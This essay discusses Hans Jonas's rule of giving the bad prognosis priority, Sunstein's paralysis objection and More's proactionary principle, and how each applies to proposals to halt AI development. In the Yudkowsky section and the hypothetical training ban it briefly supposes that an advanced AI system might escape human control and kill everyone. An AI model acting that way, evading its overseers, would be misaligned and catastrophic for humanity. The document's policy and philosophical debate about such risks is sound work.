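# Fear-first ethics and AI development: the paralysis and anti-progress objections to Hans Jonas, and the replies

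## Jonas's rule of giving the bad prognosis priority, and its use on AI

A fear-first ethics of technology gives a serious forecast of disaster more weight than a forecast of benefit, at least where humanity as a whole stands to lose. The philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) set out the best-known version in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Jonas was thinking of nuclear war, ecological ruin and genetic engineering. His reasoning has since entered the debate on artificial intelligence, where some researchers think that AI systems more capable than people could kill everyone. Some critics object that this kind of reasoning forbids every course of action and so can't guide decisions. Others object that it does guide decisions, but that following it would mean losing medical advances, scientific progress and lives.

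### Jonas and his imperative

Jonas came from a German Jewish family and studied philosophy with Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger. He left Germany in 1933, the year Heidegger joined the Nazi party, fought in the British army, and later taught at the New School for Social Research in New York. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) describes three stages in his work: studies of ancient Gnosticism, a philosophy of living things, and the ethics of technology that he developed fully in his 1979 book.

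That ethics starts from a complaint about older moral theories. Jonas (1972) argues in *Technology and Responsibility* that they assume human actions have only short-range effects. In these theories, a good person dealt well with neighbours, friends, enemies and rulers living at the same time, and left distant consequences to fate. Nature needed no moral protection because ploughs and fishing nets could not do it lasting harm. Modern technology makes this assumption false, because its effects spread across the planet, accumulate, and outlast the people who cause them.

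Jonas thinks that even Kant's categorical imperative fails to rule out the new danger. Kant asks whether an agent could will, without contradicting himself, that everyone should act as he does. But someone could consistently will that humanity come to an end, or that people now alive gain their happiness through the misery or non-existence of later generations. So Jonas adds a different command: see to it that "the effects of your action are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He addresses it to public policy more than to private conduct, since private acts seldom affect the distant future. Because the command requires "genuine" human life, survival alone does not satisfy it if the survivors have lost what made their lives human.

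### What fear finds out, and what the bad prognosis decides

Jonas's method has two steps, which discussions of it often confuse. One is what he calls the heuristics of fear, a method by which people discover their own values. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) quotes a passage in which Jonas holds that we find out what we stand to lose only when we see it threatened. People recognise an evil sooner than they can describe the corresponding good, so a moral philosopher should consult fears before wishes.

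In this method, someone must first imagine the distant harm, with the help of the best available science, and people must then let the thought of it move them. People have to cultivate the fear Jonas wants, unlike the fear of a violent death, because they will not share the fate of people who live three hundred years from now.

His 1972 essay contains a good example. Suppose that biologists learn to postpone death indefinitely. If everyone benefits, births must fall in proportion, and in the extreme case a society that abolished death would have to abolish procreation as well. The result would be a world of old people who already know one another, with no children to see anything for the first time. On imagining this, a reader may find that he values the arrival of new people, something he had never had reason to defend. Jonas says that he is neither predicting such a world nor passing judgement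 on it. (The example is an awkward one for him, since extra years of life are among the chief benefits that his critics accuse him of throwing away.)

An imagined loss can teach this lesson even if the loss never happens. So at this stage Jonas needs forecasts to show only what is possible, which is enough to reveal a principle. He calls the heuristics of fear a useful first word in the search for the good, but not the last.

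The other step, the priority of the bad prognosis, is a rule for decisions. Jonas derives it from the combination of high stakes and unreliable prediction. When forecasts conflict, the "pragmatic rule" is "to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". An ordinary cost-benefit analyst would multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, so a large enough benefit could outweigh a small enough chance of catastrophe. Jonas does not allow that trade when the catastrophe is total.

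A person can take either step without the other. Someone may discover through fear how much she values human judgement, and still conclude that a given machine poses little threat to it. Someone else may adopt the decision rule on purely formal grounds, without using her imagination at all. The two objections, about paralysis and lost progress, concern the decision rule. Showing that fear is an unpleasant or unreliable emotion counts only against the method of discovery.

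### Three grounds and a limit

Why should the bad forecast win? The second chapter of the book gives three grounds.

Large ventures allow no trial and error. People usually learn to handle a technology by making small mistakes and correcting them, which works as long as the mistakes are local and reversible. Jonas had already argued in the 1972 essay that the effects of modern technology are both large and irreversible, and that each change leaves later actors in a situation unlike the one the first actor faced. For such situations "the lessons of experience are powerless". If a single error can destroy everything, a forecast of disaster may be the only warning that comes in time.

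Technical developments also gather their own momentum. A new power creates needs that only more of the same power can meet, and success brings prestige and money to those who extend it. Jonas describes this as a positive feedback between necessity and reward. Most developments look harmless at first because they start small. By the time the harm is visible, they are hard to stop or beyond anyone's control, so caution is needed at the start, when there is the least evidence.

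The third ground, and the most disputed, is what people would be risking. Evolution has produced beings who can have purposes and take responsibility, and Jonas holds that present people have a supreme duty to pass on this inheritance intact. Franzini Tibaldeo stresses how much the duty depends on Jonas's metaphysics, in which existence is better than non-existence and the capacity to have purposes is good in itself. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, finds Jonas's proof problematic because its premises are already moral and it comes close to tautology. In an endnote that Dinneen discusses, Jonas conceded something similar, writing that his axiom exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible views.

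Jonas's claims about trial and error and about momentum describe how technologies behave, so they could hold for one technology and fail for another. If engineers could test a dangerous system in small, recoverable steps and stop whenever they liked, much of his case for early caution would no longer hold. His claim about evolution's inheritance instead explains why no amount of benefit makes up for the loss. A reader who rejects the metaphysics needs another reason to believe that, though most people could easily find one.

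Jonas's justification for the rule limits it to total stakes. He holds that "the existence or the essence of man as a whole" must never become a stake in the hazards of action, and he leaves smaller losses to ordinary weighing. The rule therefore does not cover a drug that may harm some of the patients who take it, or a bridge that may collapse. Jonas argues separately that no one has the right to gamble with humanity. The rule's limit is clear for extinction but much less clear for "essence". Jonas worried about mood-altering drugs for schoolchildren and electrodes for aggressive patients, because each replaces a person's own reasons with a mechanism. If harms of that sort count as total, the rule is much wider than if only extinction counts.

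### How the rule differs from the precautionary principle

Many readers know Jonas's idea as the precautionary principle, a family of rules about acting against a danger before anyone has proved that it is real. The weak form allows protective measures by holding that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put them off, as governments agreed for serious environmental threats in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The strong form requires the authorities to restrict any activity that might do serious harm until somebody, usually the person who wants to go ahead, has shown that it is safe. If early laboratory results cast some suspicion on a new pesticide, for example, a regulator may restrict it under the weak form and must restrict it under the strong form.

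Scholars commonly credit Jonas with the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, though he never used its name. Both his rule and the principle guide public policy and ask people to take care beforehand. His rule resembles the principle's strong form in making restraint a duty, but it is far narrower, since the pesticide would not trigger it.

Guillaume finds further differences between the precautionary principle and Jonas's ethics that matter for AI. The principle is a legal and political tool for managing particular risks, and economic considerations moderate it, whereas Jonas offers a general moral obligation towards the future. Measures under the principle are provisional, and regulators adjust them as the science improves, but Jonas thought that the uncertainty would never go away. A regulator would want to know how probable the worst case is, but on Guillaume's reading,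 its possibility is enough for Jonas. Guillaume regards the precautionary principle as too weak for the dangers it is meant to meet. He also admits that Jonas's stronger ethics is in tension with democratic procedure.

It is possible to estimate the losses from a provisional restriction that ends when the evidence improves. But if the uncertainty is permanent, the restriction may be permanent too.

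### Jonas in the argument for halting AI

Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção* ("Between destruction and redemption"), connects Jonas directly to AI. The article, in the Brazilian philosophy journal *Poiesis*, uses Jonas to defend Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.

The dispute that Henriques takes up began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than thirty thousand people had signed it by the middle of June. Yudkowsky did not, because he thought it asked for too little, as he explained in *Time* magazine. He argued that the danger begins when a system becomes more intelligent than people, that a laboratory might cross this threshold without noticing,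 and that nobody yet knows how to make such a system care about human beings or sentient life in general. In his view, a hostile system would not stay inside computers for long, since laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers e-mail them, and the research needed for safety could take thirty years or more. He therefore proposed an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with limits on computing power, tracking of specialised chips, international agreements, and air strikes on data centres that broke the ban.

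Henriques says that he cannot judge the technical claims, and his moral argument is conditional on them. Following Jonas, he asks developers and governments to project a technology's long-term effects, cultivate the right kind of fear, and then decide, giving the bad prognosis priority over the good one. He calls this fear *temor* in Portuguese, as opposed to *medo*, the fright that stops people from acting. He concludes that, on Jonas's terms, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity is already a reason to pause.

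Henriques does not work through Jonas's three grounds, but two of them appear in the material he quotes. Yudkowsky makes the argument about trial and error when he says that nobody can learn from a failed first attempt at superhuman AI, because everyone would be dead. The argument about momentum appears in a passage from the journalist Ezra Klein, who describes companies and countries in a race where each expects the others to speed up if it slows down. That race is a reason to act early, but also a reason to doubt that anyone can act, which is why Henriques himself calls the halt utopian.

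The weak step in Henriques's argument is from the possibility of disaster to a halt. Jonas said that knowledge of mere possibilities was fully adequate for finding principles, where a thought experiment serves as an illustration, but Henriques lets a mere possibility settle a decision. Guillaume would probably accept this as a fair reading of Jonas, but by this standard nearly any powerful technology could be halted, because it could possibly end in disaster. A 2022 survey that Henriques cites would give him better support. The AI experts surveyed gave a median estimate of 10 per cent for the probability that humanity would fail to control future AI systems, resulting in extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This estimate is a matter of opinion, since nobody has observed the event, but it would support the claim that the forecast is serious as well as conceivable.

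Jonas is also unclear about how long the halt should last. He writes that it should hold until there are enough data to rule out the bad prognoses. This makes the halt sound provisional, like measures under the precautionary principle. But ruling out a disaster altogether would take a great deal of evidence, and if Jonas was right that the uncertainty never ends, that evidence will never come.

He closes by comparing the harm of ignoring a true warning with the harm of heeding a false one. If the critics of AI are right and development goes on, you and your children die, and later generations never exist. If the believers in technology are right and development stops anyway, the only result is a pause in technical progress and in the competition of capital.

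### Two objections that cannot both hold

Both standard objections bear on that comparison, and they contradict each other.

The paralysis objection is that a fear-first rule cannot guide action. Every option carries some danger, including inaction, so a person who must avoid danger is forbidden both to act and to refrain. The anti-progress objection is that the rule does guide action, but a society that followed it would give up too much in treatments, discoveries and wealth that the forbidden technology would have brought.

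A critic can press both the paralysis and anti-progress objections, but only against different versions of the rule. If the rule forbids both building advanced AI and not building it, it doesn't require a halt, so it makes no sense to blame it for the progress lost by halting. If the rule does require a halt, at least one option is open, so the paralysis objection fails.

The version of the rule depends largely on what counts as a danger. If any harm from either course counts, the paralysis objection is strong, because AI may do harm and so may the lack of a cure that AI would have found. If only threats to humanity as a whole count, and only building AI poses one, the rule requires people to stop building it. Henriques defends a version of the second sort, so the paralysis objection fails against him unless his opponent can show that a halt also endangers humanity as a whole, for instance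 by leaving it without defences against some other catastrophe. The anti-progress objection does apply to him, because his account of the false alarm leaves out patients who die during the pause from diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

Narrowing the rule to total stakes thus defends it well against the charge of paralysis, because the rule can then stop fewer technologies. But it is a poor answer to the charge that the rule sacrifices too much, since stopping any technology still covered would sacrifice as much as before.

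## Sunstein's argument that strong precaution forbids every option

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the paralysis objection at length in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and returned to it in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He is writing about a legal rule that diplomats, legislators and campaigners had adopted over the previous two decades, not about Jonas, and his examples are drinking water, medicines, crops and power stations. Since Jonas's rule covers only total stakes, an argument that defeats the legal rule does not automatically defeat his.

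### The rule under attack

Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act before the proof is complete. He thinks this is as ordinary as buying a smoke detector, and worth saying only because some people deny it. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take any costly step against global warming until people were sure it was a problem.

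Sunstein defines the strong form as requiring regulation even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. The risk must be scientifically plausible, so one person's unfounded worry is not enough, but he sets this threshold very low.

Some declarations do endorse strong precaution. Under the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, activities "should not proceed" where nobody fully understands the harm they might do. Participants in the first European Seas at Risk conference went further, declaring that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety is reason to stop. Official practice is usually milder. The European Commission adopted the precautionary principle in 2000, but under its guidelines, regulators should compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Sunstein finds these guidelines mostly sensible, so his argument counts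 more against the declarations than against the regulators.

### The argument in steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. The strong principle forbids any step that creates a possible risk of serious harm, even if the evidence for the risk is speculative.
2. Regulating an activity creates such a risk.
3. Leaving the activity alone creates such a risk.
4. Every measure between full regulation and none creates such a risk.
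5. So the strong principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.
6. A rule that forbids every option gives no reason to choose one over another.
7. So the strong principle gives no guidance.

Sunstein objects that strong precaution "leads in no direction at all", which is different from saying that it is too cautious. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) calls it incoherent because it prohibits the same regulation that it demands.

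Critics who raise the anti-progress objection say that a society that guarded against every remote hazard would spend itself into poverty. Sunstein thinks they overlook that, if poverty is a danger, a rule against creating dangers also forbids the spending. On his account, the rule therefore forbids the lost progress that these critics treat as a drawback of obeying it.

Sunstein gives three reasons why regulation, like inaction, can be risky. A ban may deprive people of something that would have kept them alive. It may also push them towards a dangerous substitute. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and some substitutes for asbestos cause cancer. Finally, regulation costs money, which can make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. One estimate is that a person dies for every $7.25 million of regulatory spending, and another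 is that a person dies for every $15 million. Sunstein endorses neither figure and admits that economists dispute the link. His argument requires only that reasonable people believe in it, because the strong precautionary principle tells regulators to act on speculative evidence, and he applies the same low standard to the risks of regulation.

A supporter of the principle might reply that it governs activities, and that refusing a licence is not an activity. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998, written by scientists, officials and activists, puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity", presumably meaning the people who build and sell things. On this reading the principle does not forbid every option, because it permits a ban. But the principle is meant to protect health, and it fails to do so whether a patient dies from a drug or because a regulator banned one. Sunstein relies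 on this point when he says that a regulation which causes preventable deaths is hardly precautionary. Someone who believes that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one could still resist his argument, which depends on counting both kinds of death alike.

### New medicines and arsenic in water

Suppose a company has developed a drug that might harm some of the people who take it. If the regulator requires years of tests, she protects patients from a badly tested drug, but some who needed it will die in the meantime. Critics call this delay the "drug lag". If she licenses the drug at once, those patients get it, but so does anyone it would injure. A shorter trial leaves some of both dangers. Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle forbids all three policies, because people might die under each.

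The regulator could estimate how many people would die under each policy and choose the one with the fewest deaths, and Sunstein recommends something like this. But the choice would then rest on the comparison alone, not on the strong principle.

His arsenic example is less obvious, because at first it looks like a simple conflict between lives and money. The United States allowed 50 parts of arsenic per billion in drinking water, and on the worst estimate more than a hundred people a year died because of this limit. The Clinton administration wanted to reduce it to 10 parts, which would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five people. A believer in the strong principle would ignore the money and choose the lower limit.

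But the spending also affects health. Christine Todd Whitman, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency, said that in parts of the West and Midwest the cost of removing arsenic had forced water companies to close, leaving their customers to dig wells with worse water. And if one person dies for every $7.25 million spent, spending $200 million a year would cause nearly thirty deaths. The lower limit might therefore prevent between five and more than a hundred deaths a year and cause nearly thirty, besides any illness from the wells. A regulator who must prevent every plausible death can adopt neither limit.

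Sunstein thinks it is logically impossible for a country to be cautious about everything, because a society that is very cautious about one risk must accept others. Europeans, for example, have guarded more against hormones in beef, and Americans more against mad cow disease in beef and donated blood.

Supporters of the principle sometimes defend it as a protection for poor people, who often suffer most from environmental damage. Sunstein shares this aim and agrees that strong action on climate change might serve it. But he points out that a ban on DDT, which makes sense in a rich country, may harm poor countries where DDT is the cheapest defence against malaria. Here too, either choice may harm vulnerable people, and the principle gives no basis for deciding whom to protect.

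### Why people think the rule guides them

Sunstein argues that many people find guidance in the strong principle, even though it forbids every option, because they notice only some of the dangers in a situation and apply the principle to those. He attributes this selective attention to five habits of mind.

Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. In one set of experiments, people who had just received a coffee mug valued it far more highly than people who had not. The harms of a new technology look like losses, while the benefits a ban would prevent are gains nobody has had yet. So people who apply the precautionary principle to cloning for medical purposes see what might go wrong and overlook the patients it might cure.

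Believing that nature is benign strengthens the effect, because it makes the world without the new technology look safe. Most people think natural chemicals are safer than synthetic ones, but in one survey 85 per cent of toxicologists disagreed. Sunstein also cites an estimate that radiation causes 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England, only 25 of them from man-made sources.

People who use the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. They buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and let it lapse as the memory fades. Americans became wary of nuclear power after the accident at Three Mile Island. The French, who rely on it heavily, had no such accident to remember, and Sunstein thinks this partly explains why they had no strong movement against it. When a country has fewer reactors, people may fall ill from coal smoke, but these cases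 are harder to think of.

Probability neglect is easy to confuse with reliance on availability. People who rely on availability misjudge the probability, whereas people who neglect probability hardly think about it because they are focused on the outcome. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) opens by describing Americans who gave up flying and bought gas masks after the attacks of 11 September. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002) discusses the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, when people there took far more precautions than the statistics warranted. Some of these precautions, such as extra driving, probably put them in greater danger.

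Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested the idea in an experiment published in 2001, which Sunstein reports. They asked some participants to imagine a study in which they might receive a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others to imagine one in which they might face a $20 penalty. They set the chance of the bad outcome at 1, 99 or 100 per cent for different participants, and asked everyone how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median payment to avoid the penalty was $1 at a 1 per cent chance and $18 at a 99 per cent chance. The median payment to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

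Participants only imagined the shock and might behave differently if they faced a real one. It is also unclear which price is wrong. If $10 is a fair price for avoiding a nearly certain shock, $7 is far too much for avoiding an unlikely one. But if $7 is fair for the unlikely shock, $10 is far too little for the nearly certain one. So probability neglect could make people fear likely disasters too little as well as remote ones too much, though Sunstein uses it to explain only excessive fear.

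Sunstein thinks the most general of the five habits is system neglect, the failure to see that a change in one place will alter things elsewhere. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a computer-simulated region, where they could drill wells, immunise children or improve the care of cattle. Many of them, including highly educated people, caused disasters, for example by increasing the herds without foreseeing that the cattle would overgraze the land.

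Parents in New York made a similar mistake in 1993. They demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, although a child was about three times as likely to be struck by lightning as to get cancer from the asbestos. They changed their minds when they learned that the work would close the schools for weeks.

These habits would explain why people follow an empty rule, but they do not show that it is empty. Only the argument that every option carries risks could show that. The habits also do not show that people fear new technology too much on the whole. Sunstein himself mentions opposing biases that lead people to disregard distant dangers, overestimate their luck, and dismiss risks to spare themselves worry. He allows that the precautionary principle, despite its faults, may sometimes correct these biases.

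America's *In Harm's Way*, a review of *Laws of Fear*, places Sunstein on the side of industry and takes him to say that the public are irrational victims of panic. That is too harsh a reading of his 2003 article, which says that mental shortcuts are hardly senseless for people with little information and that the facts seem to warrant strong action on global warming.

Sunstein's psychological claims bear on Jonas's heuristics of fear, because he would expect a vivid image of disaster to stop people from considering how likely the disaster is. This is harmless while people use the image only to discover what they value, but harmful once they go on to make a decision.

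### Exceptions for catastrophe and irreversible harm

In the 2003 article, Sunstein considers whether another rule could rescue the strong principle. Under maximin (he calls it "minimax" there), a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule can give an answer when every option is risky, because one worst case is usually worse than another.

Sunstein had three reservations about maximin. It is a different principle from strong precaution, and its supporters should defend it under its own name. It would also direct limited public money towards the least understood hazards, because the less people know about a hazard, the worse its worst case looks. And research often reduces ignorance, so learning more may be better than preparing for the worst.

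Two years later he defended maximin by name, for a narrow class of cases. Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear*, a chapter of *Laws of Fear*, proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which people cannot assign a probability. He thinks regulators facing such risks "might well do best" to eliminate the worst of the worst cases, and he gives global warming as an example. He would add margins of safety for some lesser dangers. Otherwise, he wants regulators to attend closely to costs and benefits and to practise what he calls libertarian paternalism, steering people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose.

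Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, also argues that when regulators know neither the size nor the likelihood of an irreversible harm, they should pay to keep the power to prevent it later. The idea comes from finance, where an investor can buy an option, which is a right to trade later with no duty to do so. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this as paying a premium to freeze things as they are while new information comes in.

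Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. A rule against all irreversible losses would therefore bring the paralysis back, since the death of a patient waiting for a drug is irreversible too. One way out is to ask which course keeps more choices open. On this approach, waiting makes sense only while somebody is likely to learn something before those choices expire. This could justify a pause to allow time for safety research, but Jonas could not use it to justify a halt, because he thought that the uncertainty would never go away.

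### When maximin is reasonable, and the case of AI

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, examines the conditions for maximin more closely and applies them to AI, among other things. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein starts from John Rawls's three conditions for using maximin, which are that nobody can assign reliable probabilities, that the chooser cares little for gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and that the options she rejects have outcomes she could hardly accept.

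The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a version of the precautionary principle. In his example, you choose between two options. With the first, you will either receive $100 or be shot. With the second, you will receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favors the second when you have no idea of the odds. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so the principle doesn't require anyone to guard against far-fetched disasters.

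Sunstein objects that people seldom care so little about the gains. If a disaster costs almost nothing to prevent, everyone will agree to prevent it without needing a theory. Regulators argue about cases where prevention is expensive. He also thinks that complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare, because officials can often at least put the chance of a catastrophe within a range, such as 1 to 5 per cent.

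But Sunstein defends maximin against two objections from economists. The first is that only someone infinitely averse to risk would use it. He replies that this assumes the person has probabilities, when by hypothesis she has none. The second is that everyone has probabilities, since people's choices reveal them. He answers that his two Labradors' choices reveal probabilities in the same sense, yet the dogs may still face real uncertainty about strangers and mysterious noises.

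He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first. If the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial, it is a poor reason to give up the chance of 15, but if it is a matter of life and death, maximin looks much better. Officials can often answer such questions without knowing any probabilities, so they can still roughly weigh costs and benefits.

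For AI, both the possible harm and the benefits lost by preventing it may be very large. Sunstein notes that some people think AI carries an uncertain risk of human extinction. He says that if strict measures are right, one reason is that the possible harm is catastrophic and nobody can put a probability on it. But he also says that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

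Comparing possible costs and benefits can settle some cases even without probabilities. If some use of AI cost $500 million and its benefits lay anywhere between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban would be a mistake whatever the odds. But if the costs might include extinction, the benefits might exceed $2 trillion, and nobody knew the odds of either, this method would fail. Sunstein does not claim to have a solution and describes the end of the article as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

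Much therefore depends on whether anyone can estimate the danger. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and thinks nobody has a basis for answering. If he is right, the median estimate of 10 per cent from the 2022 survey of AI experts is no use to a regulator, and AI may be one of the rare cases in which maximin remains a reasonable choice. A regulator who trusts the estimate would instead have to weigh the possible harms against the benefits. She might still reach the same decision, because a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone is a very grave risk.

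## The proactionary principle and the claim that progress is a duty

Sunstein argues that strong precaution gives no guidance. Max More, a philosopher who chaired the Extropy Institute, argues that officials who follow the precautionary principle do reach decisions, but that those decisions are heavily biased against anything new. His institute promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend their lives and abilities beyond present human limits. More proposed replacing the precautionary principle with a proactionary principle, which protects the freedom to innovate and takes into account the harm that restrictions do. His principle turns the anti-progress objection into a rule that a government could try to apply.

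### More's principle and its revisions

Steve Fuller, a professor of social epistemology at the University of Warwick, later became the principle's main academic advocate. In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, Fuller (2014) says that More proposed it in response to a report by George W. Bush's Bioethics Council, which had recommended suspending federal funding for stem cell research. More and his allies held the Vital Progress Summit in 2004. The keynote participants included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, who works on ageing, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky also supported it.

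After the summit, More published a draft of *The Proactionary Principle* that listed seven factors to consider when somebody proposes a restriction. By July 2005, version 1.2 had ten, although More promises nine in the introduction. That November he sent a nearly final text to the institute's mailing list. He had merged two of the ten factors and added a new one, that decision makers should respect differences in people's values and let them make their own trade-offs.

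The revisions made the principle somewhat more cautious. The draft placed duties only on people who propose restrictions. The 2005 versions also give responsibilities to anyone who develops or deploys a technology, and they require decision makers to set a time to review their decision.

Max More finds six faults in the precautionary principle. Most of them, such as the neglect of natural dangers, overlap with Sunstein's, but he adds a legal argument. Under common law, someone who injures another person is liable in proportion to how foreseeable the injury was. More compares a precautionary ban to an injunction that no court has examined, and the people who obtain it are never held liable for the harm it does. This is a fair complaint about many bans, but it assumes that a disaster will leave survivors who can sue and a defendant who can pay damages.

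Max More also claims that if earlier generations had applied precaution widely, they would have had no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. He offers no evidence, and Sunstein's analysis suggests a different result. A strong rule against risk would also have forbidden leaving water untreated, since untreated water killed people. More's claim holds only if officials look at the dangers of a new technology and overlook the dangers of going without it, which is what he accuses them of doing.

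### A ban on AI training, judged by More's rules

More's examples are chemicals, crops and medicines. To see how his rules would work for AI, suppose a government proposes to ban training any system more capable than today's best. Its advisers think such a system might escape human control and kill everyone.

More begins with the freedom to innovate, so he puts the burden of proof on the government. The advisers have to show that the laboratories' next system is dangerous, and the laboratories do not have to show that it is safe. More does not specify how much proof the advisers need, though almost everything in this case depends on that. If a reasoned forecast is enough, they could use the 2022 survey of AI experts, with its median estimate of 10 per cent. If they need evidence of harm that has already happened, they can only wait for an accident, and they fear one that nobody would survive.

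The government must next compare every reasonable alternative, including doing nothing, and estimate what it would lose by giving up the technology. It would have to count the treatments that AI might have produced and the chance that laboratories would move to a country without a ban. Max More also wants it to consider indirect and widespread effects. These can count for or against a ban, since letting one laboratory go ahead may push its rivals to hurry.

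More also asks people to treat natural and technological risks alike, so that a death from cancer matters as much as a death caused by a machine. This means counting the harm that disease and natural disasters continue to cause while people wait. Treating the risks alike also supports those who advise caution, because a critic who takes asteroids seriously can't dismiss a similar danger merely because it would come from technology.

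More's triage principle gives known and proven threats precedence over hypothetical ones. This counts against the ban, because cancer is a proven threat and a machine takeover is hypothetical. Taken strictly, though, the principle would also count against preparing for anything that had never happened. For example, few people would rank the danger of nuclear war between two nuclear powers below that of seasonal flu, though no such war has happened.

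The ban fares better under the rule of proportionality, by which More accepts a restriction if the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe. He discounts the harm according to how easily people could adapt to it, so the discount might be large for lost jobs but would be zero for extinction. Nobody disputes the severity of extinction, so the argument is about its probability, which Sunstein thinks nobody has a basis for estimating. If the ban meets these conditions, the government must still keep it in proportion, perhaps by covering only the largest training runs and exempting the smaller systems that chemists use to design drugs.

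Finally, the government must set a time to reconsider its decision, far enough ahead for conditions to have changed. Yudkowsky's indefinite halt would not meet this requirement unless it came with a scheduled review. More asks for a review of "the decision", so the requirement also applies if the government decides against a ban.

So More's rules could allow a narrow, temporary ban if the advisers met the burden of proof and triage had not already ruled it out.

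### Immediate threats and irreversible ones

More's ranking of threats raises a harder problem. He puts threats to people before threats to other species, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible effects before transient ones. These criteria often produce the same ranking. A factory poisoning a town's wells with a chemical that never breaks down is an immediate, certain and lasting threat, so More would deal with it before a temporary bad smell.

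With advanced AI, immediacy and irreversibility support different priorities. Patients are dying now, so an AI system that could save some of them would address an immediate and certain threat. Human extinction would come later, if at all, but it would be permanent. The criteria are lettered (a) to (d), but More doesn't make clear whether the order matters. If it does, immediacy comes before irreversibility and saving the patients takes priority. If the criteria have equal weight, the two conflict and More gives no rule for deciding between them. A similar conflict arises even within (d), which gives priority to both more certain threats and irreversible effects.

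An opponent of the ban might reply that a patient's death is irreversible too, which brings back Sunstein's point that every loss is irreversible in a sense. To use irreversibility as a criterion, people need a way to distinguish the loss of one person from a loss that leaves nobody to recover. Jonas makes that distinction with his idea of a total stake, and More has nothing equivalent.

A supporter of the ban might dispute that the threat is distant. If she expects a dangerous system within five years, the threat is about as near as the deaths of many people already diagnosed with cancer. The disagreement then depends largely on forecasts of how fast AI will improve.

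More also asks decision makers to prefer the measure with the highest expected value, the probability-weighted total used in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He thinks they will do this by giving priority to more certain threats, but the two rules can favour different measures. Suppose one measure would certainly save 1,000 lives and another would remove a 1 per cent chance of 200,000 deaths. The second has the higher expected value because it saves 2,000 lives on average, but the first deals with the more certain threat. Expected value already accounts for uncertainty, so an extra preference for certainty counts uncertainty twice.

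Without that extra preference, More's arithmetic supports innovation much less than he seems to expect. A 1 per cent chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which is more than the number of people who die from all causes in a year. The ban could still be a mistake on this reckoning if the delay caused more deaths than it prevented, and several writers have tried to estimate how many it would cause. Jonas would refuse to make this calculation, but a consistent follower of More would have to make it, and might reach Jonas's conclusion.

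### Learning by acting

More mainly disagrees with Jonas about trial and error, which Jonas thinks large ventures do not allow. More replies that people learn by acting as well as by looking ahead, and that a society that halts a technology loses the chance to find out what the technology does.

Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, made this the centre of his own version. In *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he points out that early motorists worried about exploding engines and failing brakes, but the larger harms of cars were pollution, traffic jams and long commutes. Testing one car could not have revealed these, because they appear only when nearly everyone drives. Kelly concludes that people should try a new technology at once, test it for as long as it exists, compensate anyone it harms, and redirect it rather than ban it. He would move DDT, for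 example, from spraying crops to protecting homes against malaria. Fuller likewise argues, in the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, that no amount of laboratory work, simulation or clinical trials can replace direct intervention in the real world.

Kelly keeps something like Jonas's heuristics of fear, since he wants people to imagine as many horrors as glories before they start. But he treats this as a way to prepare, and unlike Jonas, he does not let the imagined horrors decide whether to go ahead.

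The car is good evidence that small tests miss large effects, and also for Jonas's worry that by the time such effects show, people can no longer turn back. Fuller concedes that opponents of innovations were often strictly correct, as when they predicted that cars would foul the air. He adds that a new generation grew up preferring speed and convenience, and that engineers and lawmakers dealt with the worst of the pollution. He argues that values adapt. But a loss that people have adapted to can still be a loss. The people in Jonas's imagined world without children might be quite content, and Jonas would still think that something essential was gone.

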